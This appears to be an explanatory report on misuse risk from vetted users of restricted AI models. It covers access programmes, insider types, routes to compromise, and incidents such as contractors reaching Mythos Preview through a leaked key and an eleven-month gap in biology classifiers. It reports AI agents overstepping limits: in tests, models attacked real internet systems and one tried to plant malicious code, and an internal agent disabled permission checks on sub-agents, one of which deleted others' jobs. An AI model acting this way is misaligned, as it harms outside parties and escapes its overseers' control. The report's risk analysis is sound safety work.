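# Insider and organisational compromise among vetted users of restricted AI systems

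## What does restricting an AI system to vetted users mean, and who has such access now?

Restricted access means offering an AI system, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, only to approved people and organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build some of the most capable AI models, all ran such programmes in 2026 for models that are unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic also offers restricted access for work in biology and chemistry. A system's vetted user population is everyone who can use it because they or their employer has been approved.

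Approving users does not remove the danger that led to the restriction. An approved person may be an insider, someone who uses authorised access to do harm or lets others do so. An outsider may also take control of an approved organisation's accounts, keys or systems, which is called organisational compromise. The remaining risk depends first on who has access and on what terms, and those terms vary considerably between programmes.

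### One capability, two uses

Defenders and attackers both need to find the flaws in a program before they can fix or exploit them. Anthropic ran into this overlap early in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives these skills as the main reason for not making the model generally available.

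The wording of a request seldom shows how the person intends to use the answer. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to patch the code or to break into somebody else's system. A filter strict enough to stop attackers will often also stop people who want to patch their code.

Biology has the same problem, and Anthropic has tried to measure it there. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet but no Claude model. The other had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consultancy Deloitte gave the first group an average score of 25% and the second 63%. Every plan still contained critical failures, so the trial is evidence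 that the model improved plans on paper, not that it would have led to a working weapon. By June 2026 Anthropic was more worried, and judged that its newest model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced people or groups that intend serious harm. Yet life sciences companies have legitimate reasons to ask about much of the same material, and Anthropic describes its criteria for refusing requests on these topics as quite broad.

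### Why developers neither release such models nor withhold them

The case against open release is that current safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that general access to Mythos-level abilities would need safeguards that were both strong and precise, and that it knew of no developer that had them. One week later it released a model of that class to the public, but only by sacrificing precision. The public version sends most cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, regardless of who asks them.

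The developers argue against withholding the models because defenders need a head start. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without protections. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reasons similarly, calling early access an "adaptation window" for defenders. These are forecasts by firms that also sell the models, but they explain why the companies treat restriction as temporary, with the number of vetted users growing until either the safeguards improve or the capability becomes common.

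### Classifiers, exemptions, partners and vendors

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is a weak barrier by itself. Many publicly known jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to comply anyway, defeat it on most current models. Anthropic therefore adds blocking classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers as they pass and stop those they classify as dangerous.

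An exemption lets a vetted user work without some or all of these classifiers. Anthropic grants exemptions after a manual review, where a customer's legitimate business needs require them. Until late 2025 it could exempt a large organisation as a whole. Since 19 November 2025 it has exempted only individual employees of large organisations who can show that they need it, though it still reviews the security of the organisation as a whole. The change affects how many people are exempt, because an organisation-wide exemption covers every employee who can log in.

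A partner organisation is a company, laboratory or public body that holds restricted access for its staff. A vendor is an outside firm that works for the developer or a partner and whose staff or systems can access the AI system. Anthropic, for instance, hires workers through data-work platforms to compare model answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. A count of partner organisations omits these workers, even where their access is as good as a partner's.

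### Four forms of access

Project Glasswing is the clearest case of a limited release to chosen organisations. Anthropic announced it in early April 2026 with roughly 50 initial partners, all of which maintain important software, and let them use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic therefore chose partners according to how much damage an attack on them would do, and that potential damage also makes them attractive targets for capable attackers.

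Google's Fairwind Program is similar but larger. Google had already restricted one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners in July 2026 without publishing its selection criteria, as TechRepublic reported in *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). When Fairwind opened on 2 September, Flynn said it had more than 650 partners. A partner may give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams (penetration testers attack their own employer's systems to test them). According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page, partners must also track which employees have access and how they use it, and may not share or resell it.

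OpenAI gives users tiered access after identity checks. It started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, and acknowledged that its automated monitors might hinder legitimate security specialists. *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026), a second-hand account from April, reports that solo researchers verify their identity online and companies apply through an OpenAI representative. The higher tiers include GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI trained further to refuse less security work. *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, a machine-written summary of OpenAI's announcement, adds that only vetted vendors and researchers received it at first. On 16 April, OpenAI named 17 participating organisations in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Eight were banks or other financial firms, and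 the rest were technology and security companies. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and British government institutes that test AI models.

A person can join OpenAI's programme without an employer, whereas Glasswing and Fairwind admit organisations, which choose which of their staff get access and can monitor them at work. A freelance researcher in OpenAI's programme has passed its check, but no company security team monitors how the account is used or by whom.

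Exemptions differ from all of these because the model may be an ordinary commercial one that other customers use with the classifiers switched on. Anthropic disclosed three groups of exempt users in February 2026. One major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users held exemptions of various kinds. The third group uses Claude Gov, a product for US national security work that Anthropic has trained to refuse less and offers only on isolated government networks. Its users need a US Secret or Top Secret clearance, so the government, rather than Anthropic, vets individuals. Anthropic was willing to serve as many authorised users as its capacity allowed, and in February it did not monitor how they used the product.

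Anthropic has since turned exemptions for security work into a standing scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Verified organisations can use several commercial Claude models for defensive tasks with the default dual-use restrictions lifted. The scheme became available in preview to Google Cloud customers on 14 September 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

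Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are configurations of one model, with identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted Glasswing partners, according to its *System Card* for the two models (June 2026). Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. When one of them triggers in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 does much better on tasks such as developing exploits.

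Anthropic's testing suggested that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible. Someone with an approved Mythos 5 account does not need to break them, so the better the public safeguards become, the more an attacker gains by targeting an approved account instead. Unlike Mythos 5, GPT-5.4-Cyber and Google's Flash Cyber models are separately trained variants, but approved accounts for them appeal to attackers for the same reason.

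Who belongs to these groups can also change suddenly, for reasons that have little to do with the users. Days after the June launch, a US export control directive barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the security training organisation SANS. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

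### How large the populations are

Some developers report the number of organisations with access, and others report the number of people. For Claude Gov, the only figure is for those who could qualify for access.

| Programme | Date of figure | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic), initial partners | April 2026 | about 50 | not stated |
| Project Glasswing, with the June expansion | 2 June 2026 | about 200, if all the new ones met the security requirements | not stated |
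| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | April 2026 | hundreds of teams | thousands |
| Fairwind Program (Google) | 2 September 2026 | more than 650 | not stated |
| Classifier exemptions at one life sciences company (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 1 | up to 10,000 |
| Other classifier exemptions (Anthropic) | February 2026 | not stated | a few hundred |
| Claude Gov (Anthropic) | February 2026 | not stated | millions hold the required clearances; actual users not stated |

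Several of these numbers may overstate actual access. The 10,000 is a maximum, and the company may have used far fewer. The OpenAI figures come from second-hand accounts of an expansion that was then under way, so they may be OpenAI's target rather than the number it had already admitted. The millions of clearance holders are eligible to use Claude Gov, but most may never open it. The rows also cannot be added together, because one bank or security firm may belong to several programmes.

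The number of organisations with access does not show how many people have it. If each Fairwind partner gave access to 15 employees (a number chosen only for illustration), the programme would have about 9,750 users, close to the upper limit for Anthropic's single life sciences customer. With 100 employees each, it would have 65,000. Both counts matter because each additional person is another possible insider and each additional organisation adds a network that an outsider could break into.

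If the life sciences company used its full allowance, it would account for more than nine in ten exempt users outside Claude Gov. The safety of that group would then depend mainly on one employer's hiring, offboarding and account security.

### The position in December 2026

Google's handling of Gemini 4 Argon shows that a restriction can be short and that part of it can remain. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Google was withholding it from the public for the time being (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026). According to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026), the first outside users were a very limited group of testers working on cyber defence, and wider access was to follow once Google was satisfied that the model was robust enough. *Google Launches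 Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that these early users had access to the model without its usual guardrails.

Thirteen days later, on 13 October, a second post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), announced the model's release to everyone. The less guarded version stayed restricted. Google Cloud listed a "Cyber Permissive" Argon as "generally available" the same day, but here the term means ready for production use by customers on the Fairwind allowlist, a list of approved accounts. Google did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and with Gemini 4 Neon, whose cyber version followed on 23 November. Google now normally releases a frontier model in two versions, one for the public and a more permissive one for approved defenders.

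Fairwind has probably grown since 2 September, so the 650 partners it had then are best read as a minimum. In November Google was preparing to give Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and operators of critical infrastructure early access to Carbon's cyber version, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*. Anthropic's exemption counts are even older, dating from February, before any outside partner had access to Mythos Preview and before the Cyber Verification Program was available to Google's cloud customers.

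On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. During the pause, Anthropic can share new frontier models outside the company only with users it has selected. Far more people may eventually need such access than any programme has included so far. Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

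## How can access held by trusted users reach someone who means harm?

Restricted access leads to serious harm only if four conditions hold at the same time. Somebody must have access to the system, intend harm, be able to turn the model's help into a harmful act, and avoid detection for long enough to carry it out. Safety engineers set out conditions like these in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For a restricted AI system, the top of the tree is:

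harm = access AND intent AND ability AND failure to detect

The access branch divides into eight routes joined by OR, because any one of them is enough. Different people can supply the four conditions. An employee who leaves a login key in a public folder supplies access without intending harm, and whoever finds the key may supply the other three.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test inside AI companies. Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, where opportunity is the chance to act undetected. For partner programmes, it helps to split opportunity into access and detection, because the partner often decides which employees can log in, while the developer is usually better able to see what they ask the model.

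Delaney and colleagues expect that, as models become more capable, the first safety arguments to weaken will be those based on a lack of means. For restricted models, these arguments have largely weakened already, because developers restrict models that add so much to what a user can do. Safety for these models therefore depends mostly on the other three conditions.

### Malicious, careless and compromised insiders

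Several of the eight routes involve people with legitimate access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Trust means access to things an organisation values, and intending to exploit that access is enough to count as an insider. The definition covers a partner's employee or a vendor's contractor as well as the developer's own staff. It excludes a thief with a stolen password because the organisation never trusted the thief with access.

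Martin and Mercer describe insiders by several characteristics, including intentionality (how far the person knowingly does something illicit and harmful) and external influence (how far an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces them). These two characteristics distinguish three kinds of insider. A malicious insider knowingly does harm. A careless insider breaks a rule or makes a mistake without meaning harm. A compromised insider acts for an outsider who has tricked, threatened or recruited them.

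Both characteristics are matters of degree, so the kinds overlap. An engineer who takes a bribe from a foreign intelligence service is both malicious and compromised. Martin and Mercer think insiders working for a capable outsider can do the most damage. The remedy also depends on the kind of insider. Training helps careless people but does little about malicious ones, while someone under threat needs a confidential way to report the threat.

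Most known insiders joined without hostile plans and turned later, according to Martin and Mercer. Known cases are a skewed sample, though, because some capable insiders are never caught. A trained infiltrator is probably better at hiding than an employee with a grudge, so infiltration may be more common than it appears.

### Eight routes to access

| Route | Did the person ever have authorisation? | Whose failure is it? | What could stop it? |
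|---|---|---|---|
| A threat actor passes vetting | Yes, on false grounds | Whoever did the vetting | Identity and background checks |
| An honest user turns, or an outsider coerces or pays one | Yes | The user, unless coerced; the employer too, if it missed warning signs | Monitoring of use; confidential reporting channels |
| A user shares or sells access | The user did, the recipient did not | The user | Logins tied to one person; alerts for unusual use |
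| A thief steals an account or key | No | The account holder, or whoever secures the login | Hardware security keys; keys that expire |
| An outsider breaches a partner's network | No | The partner organisation | Security requirements before and after admission |
| A vendor's staff or systems are the way in | Sometimes | The vendor, and the company that hired it | Screening of vendor staff; narrow permissions |
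| The developer's own staff misuse access | Yes | The employee and the developer | Internal logging; a second person's approval |
| The developer's own error removes a safeguard | Often, but not for unguarded use | The developer | Regular tests that the safeguard is running |

Vetting directly addresses only the first route and part of the vendor route. It can reduce the chance that a user will turn later, for example by identifying large debts that an outsider could exploit. It does nothing about a thief or a network intruder, because neither applies for access. A threat actor could therefore gain access even if a programme judged every applicant correctly.

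When an honest user turns malicious, the person and the account stay the same, so the developer has to detect the change in purpose from the user's requests. This is hard when legitimate security work involves the same questions. Shared logins cause a different problem. An employee may lend one to an unapproved colleague only to save time, but the records will then attribute the colleague's activity to the employee.

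Old permissions add to the risk from several of these routes. Martin and Mercer note that employees tend to accumulate access, often because nobody cancels their old rights when they change roles. Someone who leaves a partner organisation may similarly keep a working login. A check of the original approval would find nothing wrong, because that person was once authorised.

A network breach differs from the theft of one account mainly in scale, because an intruder may gain control of many accounts at once. The intruder's requests will appear to come from a partner organisation that the developer has already approved. The partner is at fault for the breach, but the developer chose the partner and set its security requirements.

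The vendor route combines several of the others, since a threat actor can get a job at a vendor, an honest contractor can later decide to misuse their access, and an outsider can break into the vendor's systems. It deserves separate treatment because developers can overlook it. In a report on ASL-3, its tier of enhanced safeguards, Anthropic listed the exploitation of trusted users' exemptions and the theft of model weights among the ways a threat actor might get sustained help with a weapon, and judged them unlikely given its safeguards. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that a threat actor could probably have been hired at one of its vendors before April. In its February risk report, Anthropic had not considered the platforms those contractors used as a source of risk.

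Unlike the other routes, an error by the developer doesn't require anyone to deceive, steal or break in. It gives ordinary users access that only exempt users should have. It can also defeat the fault tree's main protection, which is that several things must go wrong separately. The Next Web reported that one setting on those same contractor platforms switched off both the blocking classifiers and the logging of flagged traffic for eleven months. That mistake made the model more useful to a threat actor and also made the threat actor harder to detect.

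### A framework built for evaluators

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) contains the most detailed published list of such threats, but it covers only outside evaluators, the companies and independent researchers who test closed models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The paper, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project.

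Their taxonomy has seven categories of risk:

- model theft, which includes copying the weights and training a replica on the model's answers;
- capability reconstruction, or learning enough about how developers built a model to make a similar one;
- model manipulation, which alters the model itself;
- jailbreaks and other ways around its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
- credential compromise, such as the theft of a password or key;
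- access persistence, where access outlasts the period of authorisation and somebody exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model for real-world harm, as a possible outcome of these.

The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates these risks for each type of access, from asking the model questions to changing its internals. Hurel and colleagues rate a risk as high where the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and an attack would be much harder without it. Medium means the access helps an attacker but is not the main mechanism, and low means it contributes little. They call the ratings indicative and base them on research, public incidents and expert opinion rather than measured frequencies.

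Ordinary vetted users mostly have what the matrix calls query and inference access, which lets them send requests and receive answers. For this type, Hurel and colleagues rate jailbreaks as a high risk. They rate model theft, weaponisation, credential compromise and access persistence as medium, and capability reconstruction and accidental exposure as low. They give the permission to change a model's internals four high ratings, including one for weaponisation.

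Credential compromise and access persistence apply to users much as they do to evaluators. A stolen key works the same way whoever owned it, and Hurel and colleagues treat both risks as applying to every type of access. However, an evaluation has an end date, while a bank's security team may need access indefinitely, so the bank's risk of access persistence arises when an employee leaves or changes jobs.

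The paper's ratings for jailbreaks and weaponisation do not apply well to exempt users. They have little need of a jailbreak, and a malicious one may get dangerous help just by asking. By the paper's definition, that would make the weaponisation risk for these users high rather than medium.

Hurel and colleagues recognise insiders as a threat, but mainly as people who might tamper with a model or steal knowledge about it. They list states and criminals as the main threat actors for weaponisation. An approved employee who asks a permissive model for help with an attack has not stolen, bypassed or altered anything. That employee appears in the taxonomy only when the harm occurs, although this is one of the most direct routes to misuse within a vetted user population.

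### Using a model and possessing its weights

Vetted users normally reach a restricted model through a website or an API. The developer or its cloud provider runs the model, so every request passes through machines that one of them controls. The developer can record requests, block some of them and close accounts. If it learns that someone has stolen an access key, it can cancel the key and review the thief's requests.

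A developer can't stop misuse by monitoring requests or closing accounts once somebody has copied the model's weights, because that person can run the model on other computers. They can also train away its safety measures, as Delaney and colleagues point out. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, where Meta could not recall them. Anthropic therefore treats the manual vetting of exempt users and controls against weight theft as separate safeguards.

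Access through an interface still offers only limited protection. The developer can investigate past use only if it kept the logs, and on isolated government networks it may be unable to see any use at all. Closing an account does not retrieve answers the user has already saved, so a working method of attack remains dangerous. An attacker may also use a very large number of questions and answers to train an imitation of the model, a technique called distillation. This is why Hurel and colleagues rate model theft as a medium risk even from people who have no access to the weights.

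A developer can stop most vetted users from continuing to misuse a model once it notices the problem. It cannot stop someone who has stolen the model's weights, and the people best placed to steal them usually work for the developer.

### The developer's own staff

A developer's employees are the first users of any restricted model. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Some employees also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues warn that staff could misuse such models, secretly alter them or take the weights, possibly on behalf of a foreign government.

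California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but let them decide most of the details. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly asks signatories to protect against insider threats. Delaney and colleagues propose one reporting standard for all three that goes beyond the legal minimum in several respects.

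To assess means, they ask developers to report how much an internal model would help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks compared with public models, and whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff. To assess motive, they ask for a summary of background checks for high-risk roles, any violations of security rules, and the number of people the company has flagged as possible risks. They add that even excellent personnel security cannot rule out foreign agents.

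Their most specific requests concern opportunity. A developer would report roughly how many employees and contractors can query its internal models, how many can retrain them and how many can access the weights, including those of retired but still capable models. It would give a separate count for versions with reduced safeguards. It would also describe its logging, its defences against attempts to trick or coerce staff, and the results of security tests that simulate an insider working with a foreign intelligence service.

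Delaney and colleagues would send most of this information to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of the defences could guide a malicious employee. That is a good reason to keep monitoring methods secret, but a weaker one for hiding headcounts, which would help an insider very little. Anthropic has already published similar numbers for its exempt customers.

The developer would update its report every three months, or within 14 days if new evidence undermined its case for safety. Regulators would then learn how large the problem is, even where nobody has solved it. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in February that its ASL-3 protections did not cover sophisticated insiders, because stopping them would take more security than the company had yet achieved.

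Anthropic has since described a stronger goal in its August report, quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company plans to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or models. In August, it was monitoring mainly for misbehaviour by the models. Researchers read about 50 of the most concerning transcripts a week, and some internal use was not monitored.

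## What has gone wrong so far?

The best-documented failures of restricted access happened at vendors working for Anthropic. A news story revealed one in April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed more in its risk report of 14 August. None is known to have led to an attack. In the largest, about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models without the classifiers that block biological content, roughly five times the number of people outside government whom the company had knowingly exempted.

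### Launch-day access to Mythos Preview

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group of unauthorised users from an online forum had reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which summarised the story on 22 April, the group got in with that member's login and information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. Someone with legitimate access through a vendor had apparently let others use it. Choosing Glasswing partners more carefully would not have helped, because the group did not get in through a partner.

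Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. The screenshots and live demonstration supporting this account are good evidence that the group had access to the model. They can't show what its members did with it at other times, so the claim that they avoided cybersecurity depends on the source alone.

Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no indication the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that the vendor's name was not public and the full extent of the access was unclear. The Reserve Bank of Australia consulted regulators and government agencies about the implications for the financial system.

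### The contractors' key

Four months later, Anthropic described what may be the same incident. After an outside tip in April, it confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which employ people to rate and annotate material for AI training, had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. They obtained an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, and used it to run models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work.

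The path was open for several weeks, The Next Web reported, and Mythos Preview was reachable through it for about two. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. The response was fast, but unauthorised use of Mythos Preview may have lasted two weeks before it ended. That period, the exposure window, would be more than 200 times as long as the response.

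The contractors did not get model weights or customer data, and nobody breached Anthropic's core networks. However, Mythos Preview ran without its blocking classifiers for biology on the access path they used. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons and worries more about distillation, which means training another model to imitate this one.

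Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the imitation improves measurably on high-risk tasks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Collecting that many in two weeks would take about 700 transcripts a day. A script could do this, but that much traffic should have been visible in the logs.

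Whether Bloomberg and Anthropic were describing the same event is still unsettled.

| | Bloomberg's story, April | Anthropic's account, August |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | Forum members, one of whom worked for a vendor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Means of entry | A contractor's login and information from a breach | A key obtained through a flaw in a platform |
| Time with Mythos Preview | From early April until at least the date of the story, about two weeks | About two weeks |
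| How it came to light | A source told Bloomberg | An outside tip in April |
| Spread, according to Anthropic | No indication of activity beyond the vendor | Core networks not breached |

Bloomberg's story and the August disclosure probably describe the same incident, since the month, model, vendor setting and duration all match. The accounts differ on who took part and how those people gained access. One contractor could have shared the stolen key with the forum, which would explain both differences, but no source confirms this. The Next Web and ai.rud.is describe the August disclosure without connecting it to Bloomberg's story.

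Whether the two accounts describe the same event affects more than the number of incidents. The forum members in Bloomberg's report probably included people whom no vendor had ever hired, while the August account, as The Next Web relayed it, mentions only contractors. If both describe one event, the model probably reached people who had passed no screening.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

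In a much larger failure, which required no theft or deception, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where vendors' workers compare and test the models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

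The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag also turned off the logging, so nobody could find a dangerous request later without checking the raw transcripts.

The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less demanding of its two weapons categories and covers known chemical and biological weapons rather than novel ones. According to the report, a threat actor could probably have been hired at a vendor before April, particularly for a red-teaming job, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Such a job would have given a threat actor access and an excuse to ask dangerous questions.

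Anthropic had manually reviewed the customers it knowingly exempted from its classifiers, but it had not reviewed the 50,000 workers and didn't know that they were in effect exempt too. The vast majority of the workers could ask the models whatever they liked, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. With the classifiers off, the main remaining barrier was the models' training to refuse, which was easy to bypass.

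Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of real-world harm, partly because most of the conversations were short, and the company believes that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. The averages don't fully support this argument, because 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, or about 2,660 each. Most of these were presumably paid work on harmless subjects, but a worker could come back repeatedly.

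thezvi also doubts that help must be spread over weeks. Someone who has solved every problem but one might need only a single good answer. Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 gives some support to each side, since two days with an unguarded model greatly improved participants' written plans but left critical failures in every one.

### The search for misuse

Anthropic's stronger evidence comes from a search of the old transcripts. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and most of the others came from red-teaming.

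| Origin of flagged transcripts | Number | Number staff read in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All other use | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes. This is fairly reassuring about ordinary feedback workers, because tens of thousands of people had unguarded access for up to eleven months and the search left only 62 suspicious transcripts outside red-teaming and Anthropic's own teams. A person read all 62.

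The search is less reassuring about red-teamers. Anthropic had identified red-teaming as the job a threat actor could have used to get in, yet its staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Even a careful reader might not recognise misuse, because a malicious red-teamer and an honest one could type the same question. Reading all 378 would have taken little work compared with the search itself, and comparing them with the tasks the vendors had assigned might have exposed workers who went beyond their instructions.

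The search could also find only what Sonnet 5 recognised. Sonnet 5 examined the workers' messages, so it could have missed a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer. The search's coverage is also unclear. The Next Web reports that it covered every human message, while ai.rud.is reports that it covered retained transcripts. Both can be right only if Anthropic kept every transcript.

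Another Anthropic search had missed relevant material. In July 2026 the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of Claude breaking into real outside systems. In a later assessment of those incidents, Anthropic said the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and identified a fourth break-in, from January. The July scan used a different method from the biology review, so its failure does not mean that the biology review missed anything. But both reviews began after the original safeguards had failed, and both relied on Anthropic knowing where to look.

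Anthropic similarly concluded that the classifier gap suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right concern. On that view, someone who claims to have got past the classifiers may well have found a place where they weren't running, rather than a jailbreak that beats them.

### The corrected risk rating

When Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, the classifier gap was still open and the company did not know about it. The report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August, Anthropic retroactively raised the February rating to low. The new rating covered the same models and users, and only the company's knowledge of its safeguards had changed.

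In the August report, Anthropic raised its current estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the models themselves, from very low to low. This rating is easy to confuse with a separate one that moved between the same two levels. The change in the misalignment rating has nothing to do with the vendors' workers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributes it to recent cybersecurity incidents.

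The size of either change is hard to judge because, as thezvi notes, "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions, so readers can't convert them into probabilities. The biology correction still shows how a safety rating can fail. Anthropic had assessed the risk on the assumption that its classifiers covered the people who mattered, but they didn't cover about 50,000 people.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of these reports, but by mid-August it had not demanded one of the new rating. thezvi thinks it should at least do so for the next report.

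### Incidents in which nobody meant harm

Several other incidents in 2026 involved trusted people whose AI systems did things nobody had asked for. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. It had removed the normal safeguards from Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately given the models internet access. In ten of the runs, the models acted against real targets on the internet. ai.rud.is reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, whose cybersecurity classifiers were off. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

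The institute is about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find, and no one there intended an attack, so better vetting would not have changed the result. These cases do not fit the fault tree for misuse, which requires a person who intends harm. They add a risk that exists even when every user is honest. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its August report, so its account of the case was provisional.

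In a smaller incident inside Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, an open-ended job on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the agents and learned about them only because of the deletions. It believes the agent that deleted the jobs was trying to remove only its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

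This employee was at worst careless, and the damage was obvious because colleagues could see that jobs were missing. They would have had no such sign if someone had used the same unmonitored access to quietly copy information.

### Attacks through ordinary accounts

According to the blog ai.rud.is, attackers with stolen accounts or keys have also used Claude to target the systems, data, employees or customers of Anthropic's regular customers. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. The blog gives no count or dates, and does not say that any victim had restricted access. A vetted partner could lose an account in the same way, which would give the thief a more capable or less guarded model.

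The cyber operations described in Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (Anthropic, 2026) include no such case involving the company's most capable models. The operations ran from December 2025 to August 2026, and the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, but Mythos had few users for much of that period, and the report can include only activity that someone detected. The contractors' use of Mythos Preview had gone unnoticed until the outside tip, and their key worked in a vendor environment separate from Anthropic's normal production API.

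Anthropic makes a better argument from the absence of incidents when it discusses prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. An outsider could in theory use this attack to hijack an exempt customer's agent for weapons research. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help this way, because if hijacking agents worked reliably, people would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing for ordinary tasks. Many people have that motive, and a large operation would be hard to hide, so the absence of one is real evidence that hijacking is not reliable. It does not rule out a successful attack on one carefully chosen target.

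### What other developers have disclosed

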